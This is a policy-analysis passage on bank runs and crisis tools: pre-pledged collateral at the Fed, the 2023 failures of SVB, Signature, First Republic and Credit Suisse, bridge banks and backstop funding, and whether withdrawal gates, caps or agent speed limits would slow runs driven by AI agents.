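Many more midsized banks fell short once the estimate also left out loans pledged elsewhere, often to the home loan banks. The cost of the proposal therefore depends heavily on whether banks could move those loans to the Fed without losing funding they rely on. Large banks also use bonds as security for derivatives trades, and they cannot pledge those bonds to the Fed at the same time.

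Banks might lend less if they had to cover every runnable dollar. The Group of Thirty expects King's version to reduce lending and leave a safer but much smaller banking system. The Group's own version should reduce lending less because ordinary loans count as collateral. Bessent says safe assets have risen from roughly 10% to 25% of large banks' balance sheets since before the 2008 crisis. If pledged loans could replace some of these assets, banks might even lend more. Banks that make unusual, hard-to-value loans would probably have to cut back or find longer-term funding.

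In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Governor Michael Barr warns that some proposals to shrink the Fed's balance sheet would have it lend more often, and so increase its role in the financial system. Pre-positioning collateral doesn't require banks to borrow often, but encouraging them to borrow regularly to overcome stigma would mean more frequent Fed lending.

### What if the collateral loses value?

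A crisis can lower the price of bonds and lead the Fed to lend less against a bank's loans. Suppose the made-up bank's bonds fall from $34 million to $31 million, and the Fed will lend only 65% of the value of its loans instead of 80%. If the bank has pledged only the $22 million of loans it needed before, it can now raise $53.8 million, $6.2 million less than it needs. Depositors leaving at a rate of 1 per hour would use up the $53.8 million in a little over two hours.

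If the bank had pledged all its loans in advance, it could still raise $72 million, more than enough. Banks should therefore pledge well above the minimum, and the Fed should set haircuts in calm times that allow for a crisis. The Group of Thirty favors both, but admits that in a severe crisis haircuts could still become too high for the whole system, and that central banks would face pressure to lower them. The Bank Term Funding Program was an extreme case of the Fed lowering haircuts in a crisis.

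### Lending to a bank that is already insolvent

A central bank that lends against good collateral usually gets its money back even if the borrower fails, but someone else may have to bear the loss.

Suppose the made-up bank's loans will bring in only $35 million instead of $50 million. The bank then has $79 million of assets against $95 million of deposits, a gap of $16 million. If the authorities close it before anyone withdraws, uninsured depositors lose about $10.1 million and the FDIC loses $5.9 million.

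Now suppose the Fed first lends $50 million against all the bank's bonds and loans. The uninsured depositors withdraw their full $60 million. When the bank fails, the Fed takes its $50 million from the remaining $69 million of assets, leaving $19 million to cover $35 million of insured deposits. The FDIC's insurance fund bears the whole $16 million loss, because the Fed's fast lending let the uninsured depositors get all their money out before the bank failed.

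Pre-positioning can reduce this danger because the Fed inspects and values much of the loan book before a run. The Fed would still miss some losses, especially those from fraud. The Bloomberg piece therefore also recommends that banks hold more capital, and cites research showing that banks that suffer runs are rarely solvent.

The Group of Thirty accepts that weak banks should still fail, and it values central bank lending partly because it gives the authorities time to close them in an orderly way. It cites First Republic, where the Fed's lending gave the FDIC seven weeks to prepare. JPMorgan then took over the bank without the emergency guarantee that SVB's and Signature's uninsured depositors had needed.

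## Can a failing bank be resolved without a weekend?

If lending cannot keep a bank open, the authorities have to close it or find it a new owner. They prefer to start on a Friday evening and reopen the bank on Monday morning, so that customers don't lose a working day and nobody can trade on incomplete news. In March 2023, the run on SVB left American officials only one night to act.

A failing bank can be resolved without a weekend. In September 2008 regulators closed Washington Mutual on a Thursday evening, and its branches opened the next morning as part of JPMorgan. But possible buyers had already studied Washington Mutual closely, as an official explained at the FDIC's *Systemic Resolution Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023), while few had shown any interest in SVB.

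### What has to fit into the weekend

When a bank weakens slowly, the FDIC auctions it before closing it. Staff can then spend the weekend securing the branches, working out each customer's Friday evening balance and preparing the computer systems for the new owner. If a run forces the bank to close, the FDIC also has to value and auction it in those two days.

Authorities resolving a U.S. bank over a weekend have about 50 hours to announce a result, because Tokyo's markets open on Sunday evening New York time. The full period from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday in New York is 64 hours.

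If there is no buyer by then, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank, a new bank that takes over the failed bank's business until a sale. It may operate for two years, with up to three one-year extensions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Congressional Research Service Issues In Focus White Paper on Bank Failures*. The table compares what FDIC staff had planned for with what happened in 2023.

| Task | Planned time | Time in March 2023 |
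|---|---|---|
| Collecting data for possible buyers | Two to three months | About a day |
| Preparing a bridge bank | Weeks | Hours |
| Letting a new chief executive consider the job | 24 hours | Calls on Sunday for a Monday opening |

Closing a bank on a weekday morning also locks customers out during business hours, and depositors at similar banks hear the news while they can still move their own money, as many did on March 10.

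### Five banks in 2023

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of the major economies, reviewed that spring's cases in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). The dollar costs in the table are early FDIC estimates. For SVB and Signature, they cover only the cost of protecting uninsured deposits.

| Bank | Time to prepare | Outcome | Cost or support |
|---|---|---|---|
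| SVB | One night | Closed Friday morning; bridge bank on Monday; sale after two weeks | $14.2 billion |
| Signature | Two days | Closed Sunday; bridge bank on Monday; sale after one week | $1.6 billion |
| SVB UK | Under 72 hours | Sale to HSBC on Monday for £1 | No public money |
| First Republic | Seven weeks | Closed and sold to JPMorgan on the same Monday morning | $13 billion |
| Credit Suisse | More than six months | Merger with UBS, announced on a Sunday | Up to CHF 250 billion of central bank loans; a CHF 9 billion guarantee |

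The FDIC learned only late on Thursday how bad the run on SVB was. It had not been preparing to take over the bank, so its staff worked through the night with the Federal Reserve and California's regulator. They planned a temporary bank to pay out insured deposits, and promised uninsured depositors an advance dividend, which is a first payment from what the FDIC expects to get for the bank's assets. California closed SVB on Friday, shortly after its branches opened.

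Bidding started on Saturday, with offers due on Sunday. Some of the most promising bidders dropped out, and the few bids that came in would have cost the insurance fund far more than selling off the assets and paying insured depositors. After the government had guaranteed all deposits, the FDIC switched to a bridge bank. Each bridge bank needs at least five directors. With First Republic also in danger, the FDIC might have had to find 15 people in a day for three banks, so it used its own executives.

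FDIC staff had practiced setting up bridge banks, and this went fairly well. They had never expected to build a data room in one day, and found that much harder. There was also little written planning. SVB had filed its first resolution plan only three months earlier, and Signature's was not due until June. Banking Dive reported that in December 2024 the FDIC's inspector general judged the agency's readiness for large regional bank failures "not sufficiently mature".

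Tim Mayopoulos, who ran SVB's bridge bank, thinks it was a success because it gave the FDIC two weeks to find a proper buyer. Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, is less positive about bridge banks. In the FDIC's *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025), he compares them to a "melting ice cube", since they lose customers and value while the authorities look for a buyer. Both can be right, because a sale over the first weekend would have been better, but there was no acceptable offer.

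Richard Herring, a finance professor, asked at the 2023 meeting whether the FDIC could have skipped the guarantee and quickly paid out as much as 90% of the deposits. That would have let most companies pay their wages. A quick payout would also suit a bank that fails midweek, because the FDIC would need only a cautious estimate of what the assets are worth, not a buyer. But it would do little to prevent the next run, because a treasurer with $10 million at stake could still lose $1 million by not withdrawing before the bank closes.

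### When a weekend was enough

SVB's British subsidiary lost about 30% of its deposits in five or six hours on Friday, March 10. The Bank of England announced that evening that it would put the subsidiary into insolvency unless something changed. According to the FSB, the announcement in effect started an auction by alerting possible buyers. The subsidiary tried and failed to sell itself over the weekend, so the Bank of England used its resolution powers to transfer the shares to HSBC.

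The officials had almost no plan for SVB UK, but they had standard documents for every method and prepared several at once. They were also lucky that the bank was small, with assets of £11.6 billion, that HSBC wanted to buy it, and that the run came on a Friday.

First Republic's failure shows how more time can help a resolution. The FDIC prepared a bridge bank on the first weekend but called off the effort on Sunday, when it became clear that First Republic could borrow enough to open. Seven weeks later JPMorgan took over all its deposits and nearly all its assets, and the branches opened as usual that morning. JPMorgan paid $10.6 billion, and the FDIC agreed to share losses on some of the loans for five years. The sale was still expensive because First Republic's mortgages earned too little, which preparation could not fix.

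### Why Switzerland set its plan aside

The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, began intensive work on Credit Suisse in the summer of 2022. In October customers withdrew as much as CHF 12 billion to 15 billion a day, but the bank had CHF 230 billion of cash and easily sold assets, enough for 15 to 19 days at that pace. FINMA used the following months to value the bank twice, draft the legal orders and review them with foreign authorities. At first it would have needed seven to ten days to carry out a resolution, but it eventually reduced this to five.

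The plan for Credit Suisse was a bail-in, which turns a failing bank's bonds into shares. Shareholders would have lost everything, and holders of more than CHF 50 billion of bonds would have become the new owners. The bank would have reopened with capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, roughly three times its ratio at the end of 2022.

Customers started to leave again on Wednesday, March 15. By Sunday Credit Suisse was no longer viable for lack of cash, although its capital was still above the legal minimum. The bail-in was ready. The authorities chose a merger instead:

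- UBS gave Credit Suisse's shareholders CHF 3 billion of its own shares.
- The government promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets, after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion.
- FINMA ordered the bank to write off about CHF 16 billion of AT1 bonds, a type of debt designed to absorb losses in a crisis.
- An emergency decree removed both banks' shareholders' right to vote on the deal.

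Swiss officials feared that a bail-in, days after the American failures, would spread panic through the bond market. They also doubted that customers would trust a recapitalized but independent Credit Suisse. The merger let them tell customers on Monday morning who would back the bank. FINMA thinks resolution should be a last resort, used only when no other measure would restore calm equally well.

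The FSB concludes that the plan could have worked and that the international rules for resolution are sound. It wrote those rules, so its conclusion carries somewhat less weight. But foreign authorities confirmed that they had been ready, and most of the people a Swiss expert group interviewed thought a bail-in much less likely to cause a global crisis than the Swiss National Bank and finance ministry did. However, American investors held many of the bonds, and staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission saw difficulties in converting them over a weekend under American securities law.

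Nobody has yet tried a bail-in on a bank of this size, so the disagreement remains unresolved. The merger had its own legal problems. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but here shareholders received something and AT1 bondholders received nothing. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-off lacked a legal basis, and FINMA decided to appeal.

One of the FSB's lessons is to prepare several methods of resolving a bank. FINMA had never planned to sell Credit Suisse as part of a resolution, because it thought the bank too large and complex. It therefore had to put together much of the eventual deal within days, and didn't use the detailed plan it had.

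### A reopened bank can still run out of cash

Resolution can restore a bank's capital without giving it more cash. Suppose $10 million of the made-up bank's funding comes from long-term bonds, so it has $85 million of deposits instead of $95 million. Its assets are worth $94 million at market prices, and it owes $95 million. A bail-in turns the bonds into shares, so the bank owes only $85 million and has $9 million of equity, which is a lot for its size. But it still has only $10 million in cash. If depositors ask for $20 million on Monday, it needs a loan or has to sell assets quickly.

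Customers kept withdrawing money from SVB's bridge bank even though every deposit was guaranteed. Mayopoulos told the FDIC meeting that inflows roughly matched outflows only by the end of the first week. Other banks treated the bridge bank as an unknown company and wanted new contracts. Some payroll firms refused to work with it until the FDIC intervened, and it had trouble with foreign exchange throughout its two weeks. A business that might be unable to pay its staff has good reason to move its money, even if its deposits are safe.

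The executives also had no agreed pay and, at first, no protection against being sued for following the FDIC's instructions. Mayopoulos doubts that the bank could have gone on much longer like that. He wants the FDIC, on the day it creates a bridge bank, to publish guidance telling other firms to deal with the new bank as if it were the old one. The FDIC could write this guidance now, at very little cost.

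Credit Suisse would have needed public loans whether it was sold to UBS or bailed in. The Swiss National Bank offered it about CHF 50 billion on the Wednesday, then two more facilities of up to CHF 100 billion each. The bail-in plan also included a government-guaranteed facility of up to CHF 100 billion.

### Who lends to a bank in resolution?

A public liquidity backstop lends to a bank in resolution until private lenders return. Central banks usually want collateral, but a bank in this position may have pledged most of what it owns, so the government may have to guarantee the loan. The arrangements differ a good deal:

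- **Switzerland** created its backstop by emergency decree in March 2023. It could do so in days because officials had already drafted the law. The government sent parliament a bill to make it permanent that September, but parliament had still not passed it by mid-2025.
- **The euro area** has the Single Resolution Fund, with about €80 billion collected from banks. A treaty change would let the European Stability Mechanism, the euro countries' rescue fund, lend it up to €68 billion more. Every member has to ratify the change, and Italy's parliament voted against it in December 2023.
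- **The United Kingdom** has a standing arrangement under which the Bank of England can lend to a bank in resolution, if necessary with a Treasury guarantee against losses.
- **The United States** lets bridge banks borrow from the discount window. If a whole financial group fails, the FDIC can also borrow from the Treasury, at first up to 10% of the group's assets.

The euro area looks weakest. Its fund is smaller than the CHF 100 billion that Switzerland set aside in one facility for one bank, and the fund must also cover other resolution costs.

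American arrangements worked in 2023, but they were slow and costly. The FDIC borrowed from the Fed at a penalty rate to finance the failed banks' remaining assets, and took nearly nine months to repay the loans. Borrowing through the Federal Financing Bank, a government lender, would have been cheaper, but the FDIC says the first such deal took six months. The agency is trying to speed up the process.

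In January the FSB (2026) listed funding in resolution among the areas where problems persist, and its *Thematic peer review on public sector backstop funding mechanisms* (2026) was due to report in October. Rappaport and Vrbaski, who compared ten jurisdictions, see a trend toward governments and central banks lending to a deposit insurance or resolution fund, which then supports the bank. They warn that public support can encourage banks to take risks. For a fast run, the most important conditions are that the law already permits the loan and names who can approve it.

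### Preparing the sale in advance

The FDIC now aims to sell a failed bank over the first weekend, with a short-lived bridge bank as the fallback. In 2026 it is testing how quickly large banks can fill a data room for bidders, according to Forvis Mazars' *FDIC updates resolution planning expectations for large IDIs* (2026). Filling the data room was the task that went worst in 2023. Bidders told the FDIC that they would also like ordinary internal documents, such as risk reports and up-to-date cash figures, which a bank could hand over at once.

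The agency has replaced the computer model it uses to find the cheapest bid, which often took staff days, with one that takes hours. It also planned to start approving investors such as private equity firms in advance, with a trial from January 2026. These investors can buy a failed bank's loans or join another bank in bidding for all of it. But they can't take over deposits by themselves, so approving them early probably helps more with the price than with reopening on time. Hill also wants looser rules on which banks may bid for large failed banks, because there are so few candidates.

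In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to cut back the resolution plans that banks must file. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* describes a shift from strategy to practical information about how the bank works. More than half of the required content would go, and the rule would apply to banks with at least $100 billion in assets, up from $50 billion. Sixteen of the 48 banks now covered would no longer file, and the rest would file every three years, ABA Banking Journal reported. Jonathan Gould, head of the OCC, which supervises national banks, supports the change and calls resolution planning a "compliance exercise" (OCC, 2026).

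He has a point, since nobody could have used a document about hypothetical failures to sell SVB. The three large American banks that failed in 2023 were also above the new threshold. The three-year cycle is more worrying. SVB passed $100 billion of assets in 2021 and failed in March 2023, so a plan could be badly out of date by the time anyone needed it. The data room tests would have to make up for this, and smaller banks that no longer file would presumably get less attention.

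European reforms deal mostly with who pays for a resolution. Britain's Bank Resolution (Recapitalisation) Act 2025 lets the Bank of England use money from the deposit insurer, the FSCS, to rebuild a failing bank's capital, and other banks repay it through a levy. This would be useful for a small bank that is worth keeping but has no bail-in bonds. In the European Union, a reform of crisis management would put more small and medium-sized banks through resolution and make it easier for deposit insurers to help pay for moving their customers to another bank. Negotiators had reached a political compromise by late 2025 but were still working on the technical details, according to Eurofi's *EU bank crisis management framework* (2025). Agreeing beforehand on who pays leaves the authorities with less to settle over the weekend, but they still need cash and either a buyer or a bridge bank.

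### If withdrawals never stop

Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, told the FDIC meeting about a run on a British bank some years before SVB's. It started on a Saturday and developed in 20 to 25 minutes. He thought a tweet had started it. The bank survived by raising capital, but officials who looked into setting up a bridge bank found that it would take longer than they had assumed.

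The usual weekend resolution works partly because little money can leave the bank during it. Suppose instant payments continue throughout and the remaining at-risk deposits leave at a continuous rate of 1 per day. After 50 hours, 88% of them are gone, if the bank has the cash to pay. At a rate of 1 per hour, 95% are gone within three hours. A bidder who starts reviewing the bank's files on Saturday morning would then find them out of date by lunchtime, however complete they were. Credit Suisse customers already used banking apps to withdraw money on weekends.

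The authorities can stop this by closing the bank, which halts payments and keeps what is left for all creditors. In the faster run, they would have about an hour to decide. They took a night to close SVB after learning of the run. The FDIC's board can appoint the FDIC as receiver without waiting for a state regulator. Rohit Chopra, then a board member, said the board had rarely if ever used this power and should think about when to do so.

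A sound bank closed this quickly on a false alarm may not recover. Closing so quickly also leaves the sale until afterward, so a bridge bank becomes the normal first step rather than the fallback. The FDIC could prepare much of the bridge bank beforehand by choosing directors, drafting the charter and writing the letter to payroll firms. The bridge bank would also need a loan large enough to pay everyone who still wants to withdraw their money. If the failed bank had already pledged its assets to the Fed, the bridge bank might get that loan on its first day. A bank that closed on a Tuesday morning could then reopen on Wednesday, and its customers would have lost one day's access to their money.

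## Would withdrawal gates stop a run or start it sooner?

A withdrawal gate stops or caps withdrawals for a time while the bank stays open. This is milder than closing a failing bank, which leaves customers unable to use their accounts. A gate could also be the fastest defense against a run, because it needs no buyer, loan or collateral, and a bank's computers could impose it within seconds. But depositors who expect a gate have a reason to withdraw their money before the bank imposes it, and AI agents might anticipate it earlier than people would.

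### A threat the bank never carries out

In Diamond's example, 25 of the bank's 100 depositors need their money early, and the other 75 may run because each fears that the others will. Diamond and Dybvig showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) that the bank can prevent this run by announcing beforehand that it will stop paying after a certain number of withdrawals.

In the example, the bank could stop paying withdrawals after any number from 25 to 56. With any of these limits, depositors who wait get more than the $1.28 for withdrawing early, whatever the others do. Only the people who need their money therefore withdraw it, and the bank never has to refuse anyone. The speed of withdrawals doesn't matter, because the bank stops selling assets at the same point whether depositors reach it in a week or a minute.

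The range from 25 to 56 leaves some room for error. If the number of people who need their money varies between 20 and 50, the bank can stop at 55 and still reassure the rest. But suppose the number can reach 70, perhaps because many companies have to pay wages and taxes in the same week. A bank that stopped at 56 would leave 14 people without money they need. If it paid all 70, those who waited would get only 69 cents each, and everyone would again have a reason to run. A stopping rule can still be better than none, but Diamond and Dybvig prove that when early needs are uncertain, no contract that pays depositors in order of arrival can give them the best possible outcome.

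Before deposit insurance existed, American banks often stopped paying out cash during panics. Diamond and Dybvig cite a history by Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, which suggests that the runs of the 1930s may have been worse because the Federal Reserve kept banks from suspending payments. But Friedman and Schwartz also write that people who lived through earlier suspensions found them "anything but a satisfactory solution".

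### Officials may not keep to a freeze

The threat of a freeze works only if depositors believe it, and Ennis and Keister (2007), in *Commitment and Equilibrium Bank Runs*, explain why they might not. Suppose everyone in Diamond's example runs, and the bank has paid the first 25. About 19 of the remaining 75 really need their money now, and a strict freeze would leave them with nothing. Officials who care about these people will prefer to keep paying, but in smaller amounts.

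The table extends Diamond's example to show what happens if officials share out the remaining money as well as they can, each time expecting the run to be over.

| Depositors paid | Payment to each | What those who wait get if the run stops here |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 | $1.28 | $1.64 |
| Next 19 | $1.16 | $1.49 |
| Next 14 | $1.05 | $1.35 |
| Next 11 | $0.95 | $1.23 |

These reduced payments protect the bank much better than paying everyone in full. But a depositor who expects the run to reach the last row does better by being among the first 25, who get $1.28. Ennis and Keister prove that runs can start this way if depositors dislike risk strongly enough, and that nearly everyone may take part. They compare this to building on a flood plain, which people do because they expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, whatever it said before. In their later paper, *Banking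 Panics and Policy Responses* (2009), they find that officials in a run will reschedule payments rather than suspend them.

Argentina's experience in 2001 was similar. After a run in late November, the government announced a suspension but let depositors withdraw 250 pesos a week, and some people obtained court orders for all their money. As Ennis and Keister note, a substantial share of deposits left the banks after the suspension, putting the banks under further strain. Depositors who got their money out were right to worry, because early the next year the government converted the remaining dollar deposits into pesos, which were rapidly losing value.

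### Leaving before the gate closes

A gate can also fail because depositors believe it will be imposed. *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (Cipriani, Martin and colleagues, 2014) models a pre-emptive run, in which people withdraw early to avoid being caught behind the gate. The model covers both banks and investment funds. The numbers below are made up, but they satisfy the model's conditions.

A bank takes $1 from each of 100 depositors. Of these, 25 will need their money on day 1, 25 on day 2 and 50 on day 3. The bank therefore keeps $50 in cash and invests the other $50 until day 3.

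1. On day 1, 15 of the 75 depositors who don't need their money yet learn that the investment has become risky. It will pay either $1.10 or 90 cents on the dollar, and they will find out which on day 2.
2. If the bank cannot impose a gate, these 15 wait. Should the news be bad, 35 people withdraw on day 2: the 25 who need their money and ten of the informed who don't. The bank has $25 in cash and raises the other $10 by selling investments at 80 cents on the dollar. The informed depositors get their full dollar, so waiting has cost them nothing.
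3. If the bank can impose a gate, it stops paying on day 2 when the $25 runs out. Ten of the 35 have to wait until day 3 for 90 cents. For anyone who needed the money on day 2, the delay makes it worth less still, say 81 cents.
4. Waiting is now a gamble. Bad news costs an informed depositor 3.7 cents on average, and good news brings 6.7 cents. If the chance of bad news is above about 64%, all 15 do better to leave on day 1, while the bank still pays in full. (The model's depositors dislike risk, which lowers the figure to about 61%.)

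The early departures hurt everyone else because they leave the bank with $10 in cash on day 2, when 20 of the remaining depositors need a dollar each. The bank is then short of cash even if the investment turns out well.

If the bank promised never to use the gate, depositors would have little reason to believe it. Once the news is bad, using the gate is best for customers as a group, because the bank avoids selling investments for 80 cents when they will soon pay 90. A withdrawal fee causes the same problem. Cipriani and colleagues show that even a very small fee can start a pre-emptive run if bad news is likely enough.

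In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a gate stops runs because the bank's assets are certain to pay, so depositors who are kept from withdrawing end up with more than those who left. In the model by Cipriani and colleagues, they may end up with less. A gate should therefore calm depositors who are sure their bank is solvent and alarm those who can't be sure, which includes most people in a real run.

The pre-emptive run model fits AI agents imperfectly because it assumes that the bank can pay, on day 2, all the depositors who learn the news on day 1. Cipriani and colleagues consider 60% a fairly high estimate of the informed share, based on the heaviest withdrawals from single funds after Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. If agents informed nearly everyone, the bank could not pay them all on day 2, and they would have a reason to leave on day 1 with or without a gate. The gate might then have little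 effect on when the run starts.

### Money market funds in March 2020

Money market funds provided an unusually direct test of this theory. They invest in short-term debt, and investors treat their shares much like cash. In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, voted three to two to allow gates at funds that hold more than government debt. From 2016, such a fund could stop redemptions for up to ten business days, or charge a fee of up to 2% on them, if its weekly liquid assets (cash and whatever turns into cash within a week) fell below 30% of its total assets.

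In a blog post that August, Cipriani and colleagues warned that the rule could cause the runs it was supposed to prevent. The funds' trade association, the Investment Company Institute (ICI), was skeptical, calling the argument interesting in *“Preemptive Runs” and Money Market Fund Gates and Fees* but noting that practice can differ from theory.

During the pandemic, between March 9 and March 20, 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion, about 30% of the total, from institutional funds that hold private debt. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, compared outflows across these funds. A fund whose weekly liquid assets were one standard deviation lower lost about one percentage point more of its money each day than it would have in normal times, which was a third of the average daily outflow. Withdrawals also sped up as a fund's weekly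 liquid assets got closer to 30% of its total assets. The asset manager BlackRock told clients that investors were treating this ratio as an "amber flashing light".

Investors seem to have been reacting to the gates, not just leaving the funds with the least cash. If low cash alone had driven them out, they should have cared even more about assets that turn into cash within a day, but Li and colleagues found that these made no difference. Withdrawals did not speed up near 30% during the similar run of 2008, before gates existed. Li and colleagues' result also held when they looked only at changes in liquid assets caused by debts maturing on dates fixed beforehand.

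The comparison with 2008 is weakened because 30% had also been the legal minimum since 2010, so some investors may have feared a fund about to break the rules, whether or not it could impose a gate. Still, the evidence fits the theory better than it fits the industry's reply.

Only one fund fell below 30%, and it chose not to impose a gate. Investors kept withdrawing money, and in July the fund decided to close. The episode shows the harm that the possibility of a gate can do, but not whether an actual gate would have stopped the outflow.

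The SEC (2023) abolished these gates in July 2023. According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), a law firm, the agency accepted that gates "may not be an effective tool" against heavy redemptions. The threshold had also led managers to sell illiquid assets, possibly at poor prices, to stay above 30%, so funds could not fully use the cash they had set aside for a run.

Institutional funds of this kind must now charge a fee on any day when net redemptions exceed 5% of the fund, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible. Investors can no longer watch a published ratio fall toward the trigger over several days, but they could still try to guess each morning whether that day's net redemptions will exceed 5%.

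### Are deposits like fund shares?

Money funds are fairly comparable to bank deposits for large companies, which hold spare cash in both. Institutions led the run on money funds, just as the largest depositors led the bank runs of 2023.

But people need deposits to pay wages and bills. A company with payroll due on Friday may fear a gate on Thursday even if it has no doubt that the bank is solvent. The economist Merwan Engineer described this problem in 1989, as Cipriani and colleagues recount. Depositors who don't yet know when they will need their money may withdraw early in case a gate is closed when they do.

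A gate could also draw insured depositors into a run. They now have little to gain by withdrawing, but a gate that covered their accounts would give them a reason to. Exempting insured balances would avoid this and still cover the deposits most likely to be withdrawn.

Gates may suit banks better than money funds in one respect. Money funds published their weekly liquid assets every day, whereas depositors usually see a bank's figures once a quarter, so they would find it harder to time their withdrawals to beat a gate. This advantage would shrink if banks began to publish how much collateral they had pledged to the central bank. The figures would be meant to reassure depositors that the bank could pay, but depositors' agents could also use them to judge how close a gate was.

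### Freezes, caps, fees and delays

The table applies six designs to the bank that has $60 million of deposits at risk and can raise $40 million. The percentages are examples.

| Design | Effect on the bank | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full freeze | Nothing more leaves | Wages and bills go unpaid |
| Cap of 5% of each balance a day | At most $3 million leaves a day, so the money lasts 13 days | Companies cannot make large payments |
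| Fee of 2% | Withdrawals slow only while depositors think failure unlikely | A dollar in the bank no longer buys a dollar elsewhere |
| Seven days' notice | Nothing leaves for a week | Agents may give notice just in case |
| 5% of each balance held back for 30 days | $57 million can still leave at once | Too small to help the bank pay |
| Two-day moratorium | Nothing leaves until the end of the next business day | Available only when the bank is already failing |

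A cap looks best for a bank that needs time. It stretches a 66-minute run to nearly two weeks, long enough for a central bank to value loans or for the authorities to find a buyer. Small payments can still go through. Among larger payments, the bank could let through those to a company's employees and regular suppliers while limiting transfers to the company's own accounts at other banks. Some firms would get around this by paying suppliers months in advance, but that is slower and more awkward than a transfer.

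Fees do little to stop a serious run. A depositor who would lose 10% if the bank failed is better off paying a 2% fee to leave once they think the chance of failure is above 20%. Uninsured depositors at SVB would have lost roughly 10% without the guarantee.

American banks can already reserve the right to demand seven days' notice before a withdrawal from a savings account, though they almost never use it, and it does not cover ordinary business checking accounts. With notice, a bank would know in advance how much money it had to find. But if there is no penalty for giving notice, a careful agent might give it every week and cancel it whenever the bank still looked healthy. The bank would then learn nothing from the notices, and its customers could leave almost as easily as before.

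Li and colleagues trace the idea of holding back a small part of each balance to a 2013 proposal for money funds, the "minimum balance at risk". It is meant to make running less attractive. But if a bank held back 5% and then failed, and uninsured depositors lost 10%, someone who had withdrawn the rest of their balance would lose only 0.5% of the original sum, so they would still be better off for having run. In a stricter version, the money held back from those who ran would absorb losses first, so they could lose up to 5%. That might be enough to deter runs on a money fund, where losses have rarely been more than a few percent, but not on a bank whose depositors expect to lose 10%.

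European Union law lets the authorities suspend a bank's payments once they have found that it is failing or likely to fail and that no private rescue is available. This moratorium can last until midnight at the end of the next business day. It can cover insured deposits, and the authorities may let customers withdraw a set amount each day. A moratorium announced at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday could last 39 hours, which is shorter than a weekend but could give officials some of the time they need when a bank fails midweek.

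However, a moratorium on one bank is hard to reverse. In February 2018, after an American money-laundering accusation led to heavy withdrawals from ABLV, Latvia's regulator stopped the bank's payments on the ECB's instructions. Within a week the ECB found ABLV failing or likely to fail, and the bank never returned to normal business.

### Greece closed every bank at once

Greece's controls lasted much longer and did stop a run. Households and companies withdrew about a quarter of their deposits between November 2014 and June 2015, while the government argued with its creditors and many people feared the country would leave the euro. On June 29 the government closed the banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. Card payments and transfers within Greece continued, but sending money abroad required approval. Deposits then settled at around €120 billion. The last restrictions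 ended in September 2019.

Some Greeks probably withdrew early because they expected controls. But they would have had good reason to withdraw even if controls had been impossible, since a switch to a new currency would have cut the value of their savings. So the outflow before June doesn't show how much people withdrew because they expected controls.

Greece's controls covered the whole country, so moving money from one Greek bank to another brought little advantage. A gate at a single American bank would leave thousands of other banks open for depositors to flee to. It would also alarm depositors at similar banks, who might expect their own bank to be next. Cipriani and colleagues raise the same concern about money funds, which hold similar portfolios. Gating every bank would prevent this, but closing all of a country's banks for weeks would be far out of proportion to a run on one.

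### Slowing down the agents

Regulators could instead restrict only transfers that AI agents make, and leave people free to move their own money. The Fed's Michael Barr wants consent checks, which in their strictest form would require the customer to approve every transfer.

In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) lists consent among the biggest open issues for regulators, especially when an agent makes many transactions. She doubts that a person can realistically oversee everything an agent does. Requiring approval only for large withdrawals would be more practical, but it might not delay a run for long. Suppose the agent prepares the transfer and sends an alert, and half the customers approve within an hour, then half the rest in the next hour. The bank with $60 million at risk would last 95 minutes. The alerts could even make the run larger, because people could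 learn from them of a danger they would otherwise have missed.

A speed limit on agents' transfers would do more than a gate. For example, a bank could send the first $10,000 of an agent's transfers at once and delay the rest by a day. Because the limit would always apply, nobody could rush to withdraw before it took effect. Customers would know the terms when they connected an agent.

But banks cannot reliably tell an agent from a person when the agent logs in with the customer's password. A strict limit on agents would encourage customers to hide them, and a treasurer who received an alert could log in and make the transfer without the agent. The limit would then mostly slow small firms and households, which account for less of the money that leaves in a fast run.

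Breeden also asks whether financial markets with AI agents need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a collapse. She is not discussing bank withdrawals. American stock exchanges already stop trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls by 7% in a day. Investors can usually wait that long to sell a share, but stopping all bank payments would also stop wages, house purchases and the transfers that other banks rely on.

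Deposits can also leave a bank by many routes. In a paper for the same conference, Adrian (2026) warns that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in fragmented markets, and the same would presumably be true of withdrawal gates.

A narrower kill switch might be useful. If a forged announcement fooled a widely used model, the company that runs it could stop its agents from withdrawing until staff had checked the news. But if the announcement turned out to be real, the company would have delayed its own customers' withdrawals from a failing bank. Breeden raises the related idea of adding public goals to agents' objectives. An agent that kept a depositor's money in a shaky bank for the sake of financial stability would be putting that money at risk, and few customers would knowingly choose such an agent.

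### Would agents race the gate?

Suppose the bank will impose a gate once it has paid out $20 million of the $60 million at risk. If the deposits still at the bank leave at a rate of 1 per hour, the gate closes after 24 minutes. An agent that checks the bank every minute has time to withdraw, while a treasurer who hears about the run at lunch is probably too late. The gate preserves the bank's remaining cash, but any losses fall on the customers who were slowest to notice the run.

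Agents might also withdraw before a run became obvious, each trying to get out before the others, as in the "rat race" that He and Xiong found among lenders. In March 2020 professional investors took several days to react to the funds' published ratios. Agents could react within minutes for every depositor, so an agent would probably withdraw sooner than a person whenever it expected a gate to cost the depositor money.

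If an AI agent could verify that the bank was solvent and that the gate would be short, it would have less reason to withdraw, and it might respond more calmly than a frightened customer. FRAIL, the simulation with fifteen AI depositors, did not include a gate, so it does not show whether agents would be more likely to stay or withdraw.

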